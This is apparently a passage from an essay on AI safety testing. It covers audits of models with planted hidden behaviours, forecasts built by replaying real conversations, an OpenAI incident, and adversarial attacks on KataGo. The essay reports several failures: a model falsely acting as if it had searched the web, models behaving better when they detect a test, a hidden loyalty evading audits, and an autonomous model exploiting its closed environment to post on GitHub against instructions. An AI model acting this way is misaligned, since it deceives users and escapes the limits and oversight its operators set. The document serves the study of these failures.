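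It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Each model had three runs, and all three misses were on the same model. Repeated attempts would therefore not have helped here, although they may explain the whole improvement in Anthropic's game. A program that searched systematically for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. Liu and Yang wrote that program knowing what kinds of flaw to expect, the same advantage that the five-language checklist had for the booking assistant.

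The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described real steps in risk that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checked reports described something that wasn't in the audited model. An auditor can therefore find nearly every planted flaw and still leave the developer with hundreds of doubtful reports to check.

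### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

How researchers plant a flaw greatly affects how easy it is to find. AuditBench tested two groups of models with the same 14 behaviours. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that picks up a fault by accident.

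Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of it, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. Planted flaws can also be too weak to count as flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently the smaller versions based on the open model Qwen3 14B. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3 did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who reports nothing wrong with one of the other six may have missed very little.

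Other planted flaws are very hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), neither fixed prompts nor an adaptive auditor could detect a planted loyalty when its beneficiary was unknown, and detection remained low even when the beneficiary was known.

These results make planted flaws more useful for comparing auditing methods than for estimating what share of natural flaws an audit will catch. Even a comparison may not carry over to other models, since several tools that helped on the easier AuditBench models had no effect or made auditing worse on the harder ones. The 56 models also cover just 14 behaviours, all of which somebody thought to plant, while a natural failure can take a form that nobody has considered.

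### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI encountered such a failure in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The company calls this "calculator hacking". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tested whether a sample of real use would have revealed the failure in time.

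The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last reply and let the new model write its own. Automatic judges then check the new replies for failures. The conversations are sampled uniformly from natural use, so the search is undirected. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers conclude that the method would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. However, they already knew about the problem when they ran this check, and it was the only new kind of failure available for testing the method.

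The study also compares this sample with a form of guided testing. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are user prompts that made earlier models fail, so each release supplies harder tests for the next. The researchers used both methods to predict whether each kind of failure would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, 9 of which the Challenging Prompts cover. Across the releases, failures covered by both methods changed in frequency by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. Predictions from the random sample were right about the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and predictions from the Challenging Prompts were right in 7.

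This result is about forecasting, not finding failures. Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them are a poor guide to how often a new one fails in everyday use, but they may still reveal serious failures that a random sample would miss. For example, by the formula for blind search, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

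The forecasts were useful mainly when a failure's frequency had changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each failure would stay as common as before was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. Among the 11 kinds whose frequency changed substantially, it was closer for 8. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, when the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix.

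Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that a model is less likely to take them for tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from each of six conventional sets of tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A target that behaves better when it detects a test could pass a search built from artificial scenarios and then fail with users.

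Testers can also search recorded conversations selectively. OpenAI has used AI judges to pick out conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and reports that these are roughly twice as likely to contain violations. Whether this saves effort depends on how much work the screening takes. Suppose the mood worsens in one conversation in ten, and those conversations have twice the average rate of violations. Selection then halves the number of close readings needed to find a violation, but each reading requires screening ten conversations first, so it saves effort only if screening ten conversations takes less work than reading one closely. Selection would also tend to miss failures that users don't notice, such as when a model falsely claims to have searched the web and the user believes it.

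Outside researchers have no access to a company's private conversations, but they can apply the method to public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI found that WildChat works least well for technical failures and for models that act on their own, where current use differs most from the older conversations.

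### A failure that testing missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. The company gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored what it did. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it.

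In one task, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The public project it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the closed environment it was running in, then posted the results on GitHub. Tests designed for shorter tasks had not caught such behaviour.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, which it calls incident-derived evaluations. It also noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, hypothesized that this was one cause of the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better. This amounts to counterexample-guided testing across versions, because a failure in use refuted the claim that the model was safe to deploy and guided changes to both the tests and the model.

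Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that reviewed the whole sequence of actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. The company reported no serious circumvention in several weeks after access resumed.

The developer also states that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. It changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much the new tests contributed. A controlled comparison would develop two similar models, one with tests based on past incidents and one without, and count the failures that each produced later. Developers are unlikely to release a model developed without those tests just for an experiment.

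Cases like this also can't show how often deployment reveals failures that testing missed. Developers choose which incidents to publish, and they know only about failures that a monitor or a user noticed. Failures that testing prevented never become incidents, so they don't appear in incident reports.

### A failure that search found

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself. It became far stronger than any human, but those games left it with a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program to beat it. This opponent didn't play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by making KataGo blunder.

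The opponent trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could consult that copy while choosing its moves. This is guided search, but the researchers did not also run it without the feedback, so the win rate doesn't measure what the feedback added. The main weakness the search found involves groups of stones that form a ring, and human experts can exploit it without a computer's help. Online players later found other arrangements of stones with the same effect.

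KataGo's developer added such positions to the program's training, again turning failures into material for the next version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence by training new opponents against the improved versions. They also tried a more thorough defence of their own, which alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The amount of search KataGo may do before each move affects its strength, and 64 steps are enough for superhuman play:

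| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games won by an opponent trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on known weak positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more of them, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

A further defence, which replaced the type of neural network inside the program, also failed.

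During the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest opponent, and it could still beat the earlier ones. If the researchers had only replayed old failures, the defence would have looked successful. But the opponent behind the 81% figure needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It won with a variation of the ring that human players find no harder to handle than the original.

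The nine rounds follow the same pattern as the synthesis loop, which works well when a few counterexamples determine the right answer for all other inputs. But KataGo learned to handle only the rings it had encountered, and each new variation could still beat it. OpenAI's replay of past incidents has the same limitation. It can show that a new version handles the old failures, but finding new ones requires a fresh search against that version.

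Tseng and colleagues found that the defences increased the computing power needed to find failures. At higher search settings, the version from the nine rounds was harder to exploit than the original. Raising its search from 256 to 1,024 steps slightly more than quadrupled the computing power needed to train a successful opponent, mostly because each training game took longer to play.
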